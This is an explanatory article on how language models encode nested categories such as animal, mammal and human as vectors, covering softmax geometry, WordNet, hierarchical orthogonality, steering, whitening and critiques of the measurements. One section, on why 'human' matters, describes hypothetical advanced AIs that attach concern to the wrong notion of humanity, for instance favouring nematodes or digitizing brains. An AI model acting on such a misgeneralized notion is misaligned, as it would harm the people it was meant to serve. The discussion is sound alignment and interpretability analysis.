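# How language models represent the categories animal, mammal and human

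## What does it mean for a language model to represent a category?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and whatever it has learned about dogs, mammals or people must be somewhere in those numbers. Several research groups have looked there for everyday categories. Some report that the vectors for nested categories (a dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal) are arranged in a way that mirrors the nesting. Other researchers dispute how much of that arrangement comes from meaning, and the core studies were not designed to find out where the category "human" falls in it. Both questions are easier to understand after following one sentence through a model.

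### From a sentence to a prediction

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "A dog is a kind of", a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words like these usually make one token each, while rare words tend to break into several. Tokens represent spellings rather than meanings, so "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "dog" with a space in front of it are separate entries in the vocabulary. Gemma, a family of open Google models used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

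The model replaces each token with a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using information from earlier tokens. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state, so "dog" has a different hidden state after "I ate a hot" than after "A". By the last layer, the hidden state at the final token must contain all the information the model will use to choose the next word.

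That choice needs a second kind of vector. Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, which is fixed: the one for "animal" is the same in every sentence. The model compares the final hidden state with every unembedding vector and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, the study at the centre of this subject, start from this last step. With h(x) for the final hidden state of the text x, and u(y) for the unembedding vector of the token y, it reads:

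P(y | x) = exp(h(x) · u(y)) / Σ exp(h(x) · u(v)), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

This is the softmax formula. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the hidden state after "A dog is a kind of" were the two-dimensional vector (2, 1) and the vocabulary held three words. The last column gives the scores after adding (0, 1) to the hidden state.

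| Word | Unembedding vector | Score with h = (2, 1) | Probability | Score with h = (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (2, 1) | 5 | 88% | 6 |
| pet | (1, 1) | 3 | 12% | 4 |
| flower | (−1, 0) | −2 | under 0.1% | −2 |

Adding (0, 1) lifts "animal" and "pet" by one point each and leaves "flower" where it was. The gap between "animal" and "pet" stays at 2, so "animal" remains about 7.4 times as likely as "pet". This holds in general. When you compare two words the denominator of the softmax cancels, and

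log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = h(x) · (u(a) − u(b)).

Most of the geometry in this field builds on the fact that adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the log ratio of the probabilities of two words, a and b, by v · (u(a) − u(b)), whatever the sentence was. If that product is zero, v doesn't affect the choice between the two words.

### Right angles, and why they are cheap

Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. For example, (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are orthogonal because −2 + 2 = 0. To compare directions regardless of length, researchers divide the dot product by the product of the two lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. For "animal" and "pet" in the table, it is 3 / (√5 × √2), or about 0.95.

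Two random directions are usually close to a right angle in a space with thousands of dimensions, but rarely in the plane. If we rotate the axes of a d-dimensional space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is the first coordinate of the second direction, scaled to length 1. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1. Because the direction is random, each square has the same average, 1/d, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. That is 0.7 for d = 2 and 0.02 for d = 2,500. In 2,500 dimensions, roughly 95 in 100 random pairs are within 2.3 degrees of a right angle, compared with two or three in 100 in the plane.

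A language model has to represent far more properties than its vectors have dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarizes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks make room for them by using directions that overlap slightly instead of being exactly orthogonal.

A measured cosine near zero is hard to interpret, because it may reflect something about meaning or may just be what any two unrelated vectors would show. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in Meta's LLaMA-2, vectors for different concepts are almost orthogonal, while vectors for the same concept align noticeably. The alignment is more informative than the near-orthogonality, because chance would not have produced it.

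A model's predictions also do not determine the angles between its vectors. For example, the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are orthogonal. Suppose we double the first number in every unembedding vector and halve the first number in every hidden state. All scores stay the same, so the model's output is identical. But the two vectors are now (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and the angle between them is about 127 degrees, with a cosine of −0.6. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this is a general problem, because much of the field's evidence consists of cosines, and a cosine is meaningful only after the researcher has chosen a way of measuring angles. Park and colleagues state their choice openly. They use whitening, a linear rescaling that gives the vectors of the whole vocabulary equal variance in every direction and no correlation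 between directions.

### Properties as directions

The idea that a property of words could be a direction is older than today's models. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to early work on word embeddings, which were tables with one vector per word. In the standard example, which is sex, the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" points in roughly the same direction as the difference between those for "queen" and "king". Something similar should hold for hidden states. In a talk on the same study under the same title, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) give the difference between the hidden states of "She is the" and "He is the" as the counterpart of the difference between "queen" and "king".

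The linear representation hypothesis generalizes from such cases, claiming that models encode meaningful properties as directions in their vector spaces. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version, on which some features are approximately linear, from a strong one, on which all or nearly all are. The weak version is well supported. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) reports that simple linear classifiers recover many properties from hidden states with high accuracy, including parts of speech, the names of people and places, and syntax trees. The strong version is harder to defend. Yao and colleagues cite work on days of the week and months, which lie on a circle inside the model and therefore need a two-dimensional plane rather than a single direction.

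Researchers test the hypothesis in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The first is to read the property from the hidden state with a probe, which is a simple classifier. A linear probe is a list of weights w whose dot product with the hidden state indicates whether the property is present. To train one for "this text is about an animal", you collect hidden states from texts that are about animals and texts that aren't, and fit w to tell them apart. The second way is to intervene on the hidden state. In steering, you add a vector to it and check whether the output changes as predicted. Activation Addition, a well-known steering method, gets its vector from a pair of contrasting prompts such as "love" and "hate".

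A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, which is why the steering test matters. Probe and steering vectors are also different kinds of object, as Yao and colleagues point out, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. They change differently under the rescaling described earlier. If every hidden state has its first number halved, a steering vector of (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to have the same effect, whereas a probe of (1, 1) has to become (2, 1) to give the same reading. Unembedding vectors behave like probes here, since they are also used to compute a score from the hidden state. Park and colleagues show that for contrasts like male and female, the reading and steering directions do coincide, but only under a suitable way of measuring angles.

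They also require more than a change in the output. By their definition, a vector represents a property if adding it to the hidden state makes the property more probable in every context and doesn't affect properties that can vary independently of it. For example, a vector that changes male to female should change "king" to "queen" without also changing English to French.

Categories such as "animal" do not fit this scheme directly, because there are no pairs of words to subtract. "Queen" is the female counterpart of "king", but "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. Park and colleagues extend the scheme to concept vectors, which stand for membership in a category, and derive their account of hierarchy from them. Choe and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I have a" with four possible next words: flower, car, tiger and dog. Adding the concept vector for "is an animal" to the final hidden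 state should make "tiger" and "dog" more probable relative to "flower" and "car", without changing the probability of "tiger" relative to "dog". This is a workable but idealized answer to what it means for a model to represent a category, and Park and colleagues do not expect trained models to match it exactly.

### WordNet as the yardstick

Checking such a claim for hundreds of categories requires a list of the words in each category. Nearly everyone uses WordNet, a hand-built database of English from Princeton University. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, describes its basic unit as a set of synonyms that share one sense, now usually called a synset. In 1995, the database held more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses. Each synset has a label. For example, mammal.n.01 refers to the synset for the first listed noun sense of "mammal".

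WordNet is a taxonomy because it organizes nouns by the relation "is a kind of", which linguists call hyponymy. A sugar maple is a kind of maple, a maple is a kind of tree, and a tree is a kind of plant. The relation carries over, so a sugar maple is also a kind of plant. Since a synset usually has only one synset directly above it, the nouns form something close to a tree structure. To get the members of "mammal", Park and colleagues take all the words in the synsets below mammal.n.01. These words are also under animal.n.01, together with the words for birds, fish and reptiles.

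WordNet categorizes word senses, though, whereas a model's vocabulary consists of spellings. Miller lists three noun senses of "leaf", as part of a plant, a sheet of paper, and a hinged or detachable section of a table. A hidden state can differ between these senses because it depends on context, but the token "leaf" has only one unembedding vector. By Miller's count, about 17 per cent of the words in WordNet have more than one sense, and common words are surely over-represented among them, so any study that matches WordNet categories to unembedding vectors has some noise from words with several senses.

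WordNet also records how lexicographers sorted English words, and zoologists might have sorted them differently. This matters when classifying people, but hardly at all when classifying dogs and eagles.

### Why ask about "human"?

People who worry about advanced AI have reason to care what a system counts as human, because any concern it had for humans would apply to whatever it put in that category. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think such concern is unlikely to arise at all, but argue that if it did, it would have to attach to the right notion of humanity. They illustrate how it could fail to, without forecasting any of these outcomes. An AI might count all life forms nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes,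 the most numerous animals. It might preserve a version of humanity edited to its own taste, or digitize everyone's brain and consider that enough.

The hopeful view is the alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. Most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away from it. To predict a gearbox, for example, you need the rotation angle of each gear but can ignore the atoms. According to the hypothesis, such compact summaries exist for most systems, they are the concepts people ordinarily use, and a wide variety of learners will converge on approximately the same ones. A model should then learn "human" much as it learns "tree". The main reason for doubt, which Yudkowsky gave in *Unnatural Categories* (2008), is that some boundaries depend on what people value as well as on what helps them predict. His example is Terry, a woman whose cerebral cortex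 has mostly turned to fluid while her body goes on breathing. Testing her DNA or asking her to solve a math problem gives a clear result, but no test settles whether she is still a person unless people first agree on which facts matter morally. He also asks whether shooting a chimpanzee that threatens nobody is murder. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth takes him to reject the hypothesis more or less outright.

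Yudkowsky's argument is about "person", and it is weaker for "human" in the biological sense, because today's humans form a tight cluster with few borderline cases. But English uses the word "human" for both, and a language model learns from English. His essay also explains why good performance on ordinary examples would not show that a model has learned the intended category. He imagines someone who teaches an AI the concept of a paperclip from examples, tests it on further examples and finds that its answers always match their own. The AI later encounters paperclip shapes the size of molecules, which the teacher never thought to include, and its training doesn't determine whether they count as paperclips.

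## How can vectors encode that a mammal is a kind of animal?

WordNet stores the fact that a mammal is a kind of animal as a link between two entries. A vector space has only lengths and angles, so a model must use those to encode the same fact. Park and colleagues propose that the direction distinguishing mammals from other animals is at right angles to the direction for animal. They derive this from a requirement on steering, and most of the derivation needs only the formula for how adding a vector changes the log ratio of two words' probabilities.

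### Categories as sets of words

This theory defines each category as a set of tokens, regardless of what its members have in common. Mammal is the set that contains "dog", "cats", "Tiger" and so on. One category is subordinate to another if all its tokens are also in the other's set, so mammal is subordinate to animal because all mammal words are animal words.

Choices between categories can be subordinate too. The choice between dog and cat is subordinate to the choice between mammal and non-mammal, because dogs and cats are both mammals. The choice between dog and eagle is not subordinate to the choice between mammal and bird, because a dog is a mammal and an eagle is a bird. Sometimes neither of two choices is subordinate to the other, as with mammal versus bird and living in a house versus living in water.

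Park and colleagues' basic condition is that a concept vector must leave alone anything that can vary independently of the concept. This is too weak for nested categories. Whether a word is for a mammal or a bird can't vary independently of whether it is for an animal, since all mammals and birds are animals. A vector that promoted words for mammals more than words for birds could therefore satisfy this condition for animal, even though it would be a mixture of animal and mammal. So they also require that steering toward a category preserve the odds within every choice subordinate to it, such as mammal versus bird.

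### Every member gets the same value

The simplest choice within the animal category is between two words, such as "dog" and "robin". Adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the log ratio of the two words' probabilities by v · (g(dog) − g(robin)), where g(dog) is the unembedding vector of "dog" after a rescaling explained below. If steering toward animal must not change this ratio, the product must be zero, so g(dog) and g(robin) must have the same dot product with v.

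The argument works for any two animal words. It also works for any two non-animal words, since both belong to the set "not animal". But an animal word must have a larger dot product with v than a non-animal word, or steering wouldn't promote animals. An exact animal vector's dot product with each word in the vocabulary therefore takes one of two values, a higher one for all the animal words and a lower one for all the others.

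Researchers can set the lower value to zero. Subtracting the same vector from every unembedding vector lowers every word's score by the same amount, and the softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the origin can go anywhere. A single origin can serve many categories. If there are as many concept vectors as dimensions, and none of them is a combination of the others, exactly one origin gives non-members a value of zero for all those categories at once. The result is Theorem 4 of the paper: for a concept vector v of length 1, there is a positive number b such that

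v · g(y) = b if the word y is in the category, and 0 if it isn't.

So far the requirement determines only a direction, because a vector twice as long as v steers toward animal just as well. A natural length is b, the distance between members and non-members along v, and Park and colleagues give each concept vector the b of its own category. A member's dot product with the vector is then b², so dividing by b² should give 1 for every member and 0 for every other word. Park and colleagues state the prediction in this form for testing. With the lengths fixed, mammal − animal is also a definite vector. Directions alone would not determine it, because the difference depends on how long each vector is.

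### A worked example

As a three-dimensional example, let the concept vectors be (3, 0, 0) for animal, (3, 2, 0) for mammal and (3, 0, 2) for bird. The table gives the dot product of each concept vector with the vectors of four words.

| Word | Vector | Animal (3, 0, 0) | Mammal (3, 2, 0) | Bird (3, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 2, −4.5) | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| robin | (3, −4.5, 2) | 9 | 0 | 13 |
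| trout | (3, −4.5, −4.5) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| chair | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "dog" and the bird vector, for example, the sum is 3 × 3 + 2 × 0 + (−4.5) × 2 = 0. The −4.5 is needed because the bird vector contains the animal vector. Being an animal adds 9 to the sum for "dog", so not being a bird has to subtract 9. The example also needs "trout", because without an animal word that is neither mammal nor bird, several other directions would also satisfy the conditions for animal.

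The animal vector has length 3 and the other two have length √13, so the value for members is 3² = 9 for animal and (√13)² = 13 for the other two, as the theory requires. Dividing each value by the squared length of its vector gives 1 in both cases, so the larger value for mammal doesn't mean that a dog is more of a mammal than an animal.

We can steer the model by adding a tenth of the animal vector, (0.3, 0, 0), to the hidden state. This raises the scores of "dog", "robin" and "trout" by 0.9 each and doesn't change the score of "chair". For any sentence, each animal word becomes about 2.5 times as likely relative to "chair", while the odds of "dog" against "robin" stay the same. Adding a tenth of the mammal vector instead raises the score of "dog" by 1.3 and doesn't change the other three.

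### Hierarchical orthogonality

In this example, subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector gives (3, 2, 0) − (3, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector. Theorem 8 generalizes this in four parts. The third and fourth examples need a fourth dimension, so every vector from the table gets a 0 as its fourth number.

| Part | Claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
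| (a) | What a child adds to its parent is orthogonal to the parent. | mammal − animal and animal | (0, 2, 0) · (3, 0, 0) = 0 |
| (b) | The difference between two children is orthogonal to the parent. | bird − mammal and animal | (0, −2, 2) · (3, 0, 0) = 0 |
| (c) | The difference between two children is orthogonal to the difference between their parent and an alternative to it. | bird − mammal and animal − plant, with plant at (0, 0, 0, 3) | (0, −2, 2, 0) · (3, 0, 0, −3) = 0 |
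| (d) | Successive steps down the taxonomy are orthogonal. | mammal − animal and carnivore − mammal, with carnivore at (3, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 0) · (0, 0, 0, 1) = 0 |

The proof of (a) starts from the dot products of the vector mammal − animal with different words, which are 4 for "dog", −9 for "robin" and "trout", and 0 for "chair". Steering along this vector therefore raises the odds of mammals relative to other animals. Steering toward animal must not change those odds, because they concern only which kind of animal a word names. It would change them if animal and mammal − animal were not orthogonal, so Park and colleagues conclude that the two vectors are orthogonal.

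If animal is orthogonal to both mammal − animal and bird − animal, it is also orthogonal to their difference, bird − mammal. The fourth claim follows from the Pythagorean theorem. By the first claim, the squared length of a child vector is the squared length of its parent plus that of the step between them (13 = 9 + 4 for mammal), and these sums are consistent only if successive steps are also perpendicular. So concept vectors get longer as categories get narrower, and the vector for a narrow category is the vector for a broad one plus a series of perpendicular steps.

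The vectors for animal, mammal and bird overlap heavily, so people who search a model for interpretable features will find them hard to tell apart. Park and colleagues suggest looking for animal, mammal − animal and bird − animal instead.

In the example, the cosine between mammal and bird is 9/13, or about 0.69, because both contain the animal vector. Park and colleagues expect sibling categories in a real model to be similar for the same reason, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The parts that mammal and bird add to animal, (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), are perpendicular in this example. If they pointed partly away from each other, the cosine would be lower, and it could be zero without violating any of the four claims.

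### Which right angles count?

The proof also moves from the steering requirement, which concerns products between a concept vector and unembedding vectors, to hierarchical orthogonality, which concerns the angle between two concept vectors. Rescalings like the one described earlier can change that angle.

In the worked example, one such rescaling adds the second number of every hidden state and concept vector to its first, and compensates by subtracting the first number of every unembedding vector from its second. "Dog" becomes (3, −1, −4.5) and mammal becomes (5, 2, 0), while animal stays at (3, 0, 0). All the values in the table of words and the steering effects stay the same. But mammal − animal is now (2, 2, 0), which makes an angle of 45 degrees with animal, and resetting mammal to the prescribed length doesn't restore the right angle.

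In the original coordinates, the direction that steered the model from mammals to birds was also the direction in which bird words differed from mammal words. The difference between the words "robin" and "dog" was (0, −6.5, 6.5), which is parallel to the difference between the concept vectors for bird and mammal, (0, −2, 2). After the change, the word difference is still (0, −6.5, 6.5), but the concept difference is (−2, −2, 2), so the two are no longer parallel.

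In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) had already proposed a way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, that makes the two kinds of direction coincide. Under it, concepts that can vary independently, such as the sex of the person and the language of the text, are orthogonal. The theory of categories uses this inner product and extends it to nested concepts, so Theorem 8 depends on both the inner product and the steering requirement.

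Nobody can read the causal inner product directly off a model, so Park and colleagues estimate it by whitening. With u(y) for the original unembedding vector, ū for the average over the vocabulary and C for the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together, the rescaled vector is

g(y) = C^(−1/2) (u(y) − ū).

Multiplying the hidden states by C^(1/2) cancels the effect on the model's predictions. Subtracting the average puts the origin roughly where the theory requires it, because most words lie outside any given category. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) instead leaves the vectors as they are and uses the covariance to change the dot product, so that the product of two vectors u and u′ is u · C⁻¹u′.

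Suppose unembedding vectors have a variance of 16 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two. The vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) look similar, with a cosine of 15/17, or 0.88. But most of that similarity comes from the first axis, where words vary a lot. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 4, which turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal.

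In a whitened space, the dot product of two concept vectors equals the covariance of their values across the vocabulary. The vectors are therefore orthogonal exactly when words with a high value on one have no tendency toward high or low values on the other. Zero covariance is a reasonable statistical stand-in for "can vary independently", but the results depend on this choice. In Gemma, the right angles disappear when Park and colleagues center the vectors without whitening them.

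Under the covariance rule, perfect values and perfect whitening cannot produce strong similarity between siblings such as mammal and bird. Suppose that animal words make up 2 per cent of the vocabulary and mammals and birds 1 per cent each, and that every value is exactly as Theorem 4 prescribes. No word has a positive value on both mammal and bird, so their covariance is slightly negative and their cosine is about −0.01, far from the 9/13 in the example. The vectors animal and mammal − animal remain nearly at right angles, also with a cosine of about −0.01. If a real model shows strong similarity between mammal and bird after whitening, it comes from departures from the ideal, such as bird words that have a small positive value on the mammal vector.

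### Polytopes and simplices

Some concepts are a choice among several categories, such as mammal, bird and fish. Park and colleagues represent these by polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions, like polygons in a plane. The corners are the concept vectors of the options. The three-dimensional example has no room for a third child of animal arranged like the other two, so give the fourth dimension to fish:

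- mammal (3, 2, 0, 0)
- bird (3, 0, 2, 0)
- fish (3, 0, 0, 2)

These are the corners of an equilateral triangle. Since the first number is 3 at every corner, the whole triangle is perpendicular to the animal vector, (3, 0, 0, 0). Moving within the triangle therefore doesn't make the topic more or less animal-like along that vector. In the full theory, each level of the taxonomy has its own polytopes, which lie in directions perpendicular to those of the levels above.

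Any collection of categories has a polytope, even one as arbitrary as dog, sandwich and running, an example from Park and colleagues. For more natural concepts, they prove that the polytope is a simplex, the simplest shape with a given number of corners: a line segment for two, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four. The proof requires that the options exclude one another and that the model can assign them any probabilities.

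If mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, steering along it toward fish would also change the odds of mammal against bird. In a triangle, steering from the middle of the mammal–bird side toward the fish corner promotes fish and leaves those odds unchanged. Here that direction is (0, −1, −1, 2). With a fourth number added to each word's vector, "dog" becomes (3, 2, −4.5, −4.5), "robin" (3, −4.5, 2, −4.5) and "trout" (3, −4.5, −4.5, 2). Adding the direction to the hidden state lowers the scores of "dog" and "robin" by 6.5 each and raises that of "trout" by 13.

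Finding a simplex in a model isn't much of a discovery, though, because nearly any small set of vectors forms one in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line. The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues more broadly that both the polytopes and the orthogonality appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

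### What the theory assumes

Theorem 8 assumes that exact concept vectors exist. In trained models, Park and colleagues expect the values of real words to scatter around the two ideal values, but closely enough to separate members from non-members. Categories that share no words also need linearly independent concept vectors, and a space can have only as many of those as it has dimensions. Gemma-2B, which they used in their main experiments, has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 such categories could have exact vectors at once.

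In this theory, membership is all-or-nothing. "Cat" has to be exactly as much an animal as "dog", and "penguin" exactly as much a bird as "robin", though people don't rate them equally. The theory also covers only the final layer, because it relies on the softmax to connect hidden states to words, and whitening uses the unembedding vectors from that step. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open question.

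The theorem also doesn't cover categories that overlap without one including the other, such as pet and mammal. "Hamster" belongs to both, "goldfish" only to pet and "whale" only to mammal. Both categories are subcategories of animal, so the theorem implies that each one's vector is the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. It doesn't determine the angle between the pet and mammal vectors, and it gives no rule for constructing "pet mammal" from the two.

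Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, traces this gap to defining concepts only by their members, and defines them by their attributes as well. Each attribute, such as having feathers or laying eggs, is a direction with a threshold, and words beyond the threshold have the attribute. A bird is anything in the region where all the bird attributes hold. To combine two concepts, you require the attributes of both, which gives pet mammals their own region.

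Xiong reports that the vectors of language models support this structure for five parts of WordNet, including animals, plants and food. But WordNet doesn't list attributes, so he had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose them and assign them to words. His test therefore measures how well the vectors agree with GPT-4o's judgments as well as with the facts.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original theory, raises a more basic doubt. It argues that no flat geometry can fully capture the meaning in these spaces, which would include the geometry that whitening produces. It starts from the idea that two hidden states should count as close if they lead to similar predictions, and closeness in that sense doesn't behave like distance in a flat space.

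Steering can change the probabilities of unrelated words. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 50 per cent, "robin" 10 per cent and "chair" 40 per cent. Steering along bird − mammal lowers the score of "dog" and raises that of "robin" by equal amounts. By the time the two are equally likely, "chair" has risen to 47 per cent. The 2026 paper reports the same kind of effect in a newer Gemma model, where it steers text ending in "to build and" to turn verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains". Partway through, ordinary steering gives substantial probability to the unrelated word "to".

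Its remedy, dual steering, adds the probe vector to the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by their current probabilities, instead of to the hidden state. The steered hidden state is the one that corresponds to the new average. The relation between hidden states and these averages depends on the context, so no single rescaling can replace it everywhere. This doesn't invalidate Theorem 8, which concerns odds between words and follows from its assumptions, but it makes it less plausible that one fixed way of measuring angles is right for every sentence.

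### Geometries built for trees

Computer scientists were fitting taxonomies into vector spaces before anyone looked for them in language models, and they often chose curved spaces. If every category has two children, the number of categories doubles at each level of the tree. On a flat plane, a circle's circumference grows only in proportion to its radius, so the outer levels soon run out of room. In hyperbolic space, which has negative curvature, the circumference grows exponentially, like the number of categories, so trees fit in few dimensions.

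*The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) places each word in the part of WordNet below "mammal", which has 1,182 entries, in the spacetime of special relativity, with two dimensions of space and one of time. A word's parent is the nearest point in its past from which a signal no faster than light could have reached it. This three-dimensional embedding scores 1, the maximum, on a measure of retrieval. The best earlier result the paper cites used five hyperbolic dimensions and scored 0.927.

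The algorithm first places the words at random points in space, all at time zero. For each known pair, such as "a dog is a mammal", it then moves the narrower term later in time until the broader one could have influenced it. This typically leaves about 10 per cent of words with the wrong parent, and a repair step moves them until the tree is right. The result shows that the taxonomy fits in three dimensions. It isn't evidence that a system learning from ordinary text would arrive at the same arrangement, because the algorithm was given the taxonomy.

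Park and colleagues say they found no connection to hyperbolic geometry in language models, but they report no experiment designed to detect one. They leave open whether a model could store hierarchies more efficiently in a hyperbolic space.

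## What do the measurements show, and could they be an artefact?

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, and report that they hold. They repeated the analysis of nouns on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, with largely the same results. Critics then ran the same code on lists of unrelated words and got pictures much like the ones for animals. Some of the measurements would come out the same for random vectors, which carry no meaning, so it helps to compare each measurement with that baseline.

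### Estimating the concept vectors

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, so "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" are separate members of animal. They kept only synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets.

Each concept vector was estimated with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a direction that separates groups. Along a good direction, the averages of the groups are far apart and the members of each group are close together. Averaging the members' vectors addresses only the first requirement. Suppose the whitened animal words average (2, 2), with a variance of 4 in the first number, 1 in the second and no correlation between the two. The second number is a more reliable sign of an animal because it varies less among animal words. The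 method therefore divides each number in the average by its variance, which gives (0.5, 2). Along this direction, the standard deviation of the animal words is 45 per cent of their average, compared with 56 per cent along (2, 2).

In general, with m for the average of the members' whitened vectors and S for their covariance matrix, the direction r and the concept vector v are

r = S⁻¹m / |S⁻¹m| and v = (r · m) r.

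The second formula sets the length of v. A word's value on v is its dot product with v divided by the squared length of v. This value should be 1 for members of the category and 0 for all other words. Setting the length this way makes the average value of the words used in the estimate exactly 1, even if they have nothing in common.

Fifty words are far too few to measure variances and correlations in 2,048 dimensions, so Park and colleagues used a shrinkage estimator, which blends the measured covariances with a simple default. They note that the resulting vector is similar to the plain average m, which helps because the properties of averages of random vectors are easy to work out.

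### Do the vectors recognize new words?

The words used to estimate a category's vector have an average value of 1 by construction, so the vector must be tested on other words. Park and colleagues split the members of each category, estimated the vector from 70 per cent of them and calculated the values of the remaining 30 per cent. For most noun categories, the held-out members had an average value near 1, while random words from the vocabulary had an average near 0. The results were similar for verb categories and for LLaMA-3.

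A shuffled control repeats the analysis after reassigning the unembedding vectors to words at random. The category "mammal" still has the same number of words, but their vectors come from anywhere in the vocabulary. In this control, the held-out words had values near 0. A vector estimated from unrelated words doesn't generalize to further unrelated words, so the result for the real vectors must come from something the members of a category share.

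The component that animal words share could be fairly weak. Averaging many word vectors cancels what is particular to each and keeps what is common to all. Suppose any two animal words had a cosine of only 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. The average of 140 such words would still give held-out animal words a mean value of about 0.94. A mean near 1 therefore shows that the category has a common component, but not that its members form a tight cluster. The theory also requires every member to have the same value, and the plots show a spread around the mean. That spread is smaller than with plain averages, which is why Park and colleagues preferred discriminant analysis.

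The split may also put "dog" among the estimation words and "dogs" among the held-out ones, in which case the test partly measures whether a noun resembles its own plural. Shuffling destroys this resemblance along with everything else, so the control can't be used to measure how much it contributes. A stricter test would keep all forms of a word on the same side of the split, but Park and colleagues do not describe doing this. Word forms probably don't explain the whole effect, but they could make it look cleaner than it is.

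### The steering table

In the second experiment, on steering, Park and colleagues took the difference between two concept vectors, such as animal − plant, scaled it to length 1 and calculated how adding it to the hidden state would change the odds between pairs of words. Steering from plant to animal should raise the odds of animal words over plant words without changing the odds between mammal and reptile words. The table gives the average change in log odds, with the standard deviation over all pairs of words.

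| Steering direction | Change between these two categories | Choice further down | Change in that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal or reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal or food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete or player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the probability of an animal word relative to a plant word by about 170. The averages in the last column are close to zero, as the theory predicts.

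Computing these numbers didn't require running any text through the model, because the change in the log odds is the same for every sentence. So the table describes the vocabulary's fixed vectors and doesn't show whether Gemma writes sensibly about animals after steering.

Steering from plant to animal keeps the log-odds between mammal and reptile words constant only on average. The theory requires no change for any such pair, but the spreads in the last column show that a typical pair shifts by about 1.2, which multiplies or divides the odds by 3.4. Whitening gives the vocabulary a standard deviation of 1 along every direction, so the difference between two words picked at random has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Steering therefore changes the odds between individual mammal and reptile words nearly as much as those between arbitrary words.

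More seriously, Park and colleagues estimated these vectors from all the members of each category, including the words they then used in the table. With so many dimensions, this inflates the effects, because each word is a small part of its category's average and word vectors in a whitened space are long, typically √2,048, or about 45. If we replace the concept vectors with plain averages, two groups of 50 random words each would already produce a change of about 9, and two groups of 500 a change of about 2.9. The value of 14.42 for scientist to contestant is higher than chance would give even for the smallest categories allowed, but this effect could account for a good part of it.

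Random words would also give the small averages in the last column. The estimate for animal used both mammal and reptile words, so both would have values near 1 on it even if the vectors had no meaning. Park and colleagues report no shuffled version of this table, so the table adds little to the held-out test.

### Do similar categories have similar vectors?

Park and colleagues also compared the concept vectors with one another. For every pair of noun categories, they counted the links on the shortest path between them in WordNet and turned the count into a closeness score, 1/(1 + distance). A parent and child score 1/2, and siblings such as mammal and bird score 1/3 because the path goes through their parent. Park and colleagues plotted these scores in one grid and the cosines between the concept vectors in another. The same blocks of related categories are visible in both grids, including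 in a close-up of the part of WordNet below "animal".

Some of this agreement is automatic, because a child category's words are also its parent's words, so the two estimates share data. If the word vectors were random and each estimate were a plain average, the cosine between parent and child would be the square root of the child's share of the parent's words, or 0.71 for a child with half of them. These similarities do remain in the shuffled control.

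The similarity between siblings disappears in the shuffled control, where their vectors are nearly orthogonal. Siblings share few words, and shuffling preserves that overlap, so shared words can't explain why the vectors for mammal and bird are similar in the real model. This is probably the most informative result in the paper, but Park and colleagues compare the grids by eye and don't give a correlation or a typical cosine for siblings.

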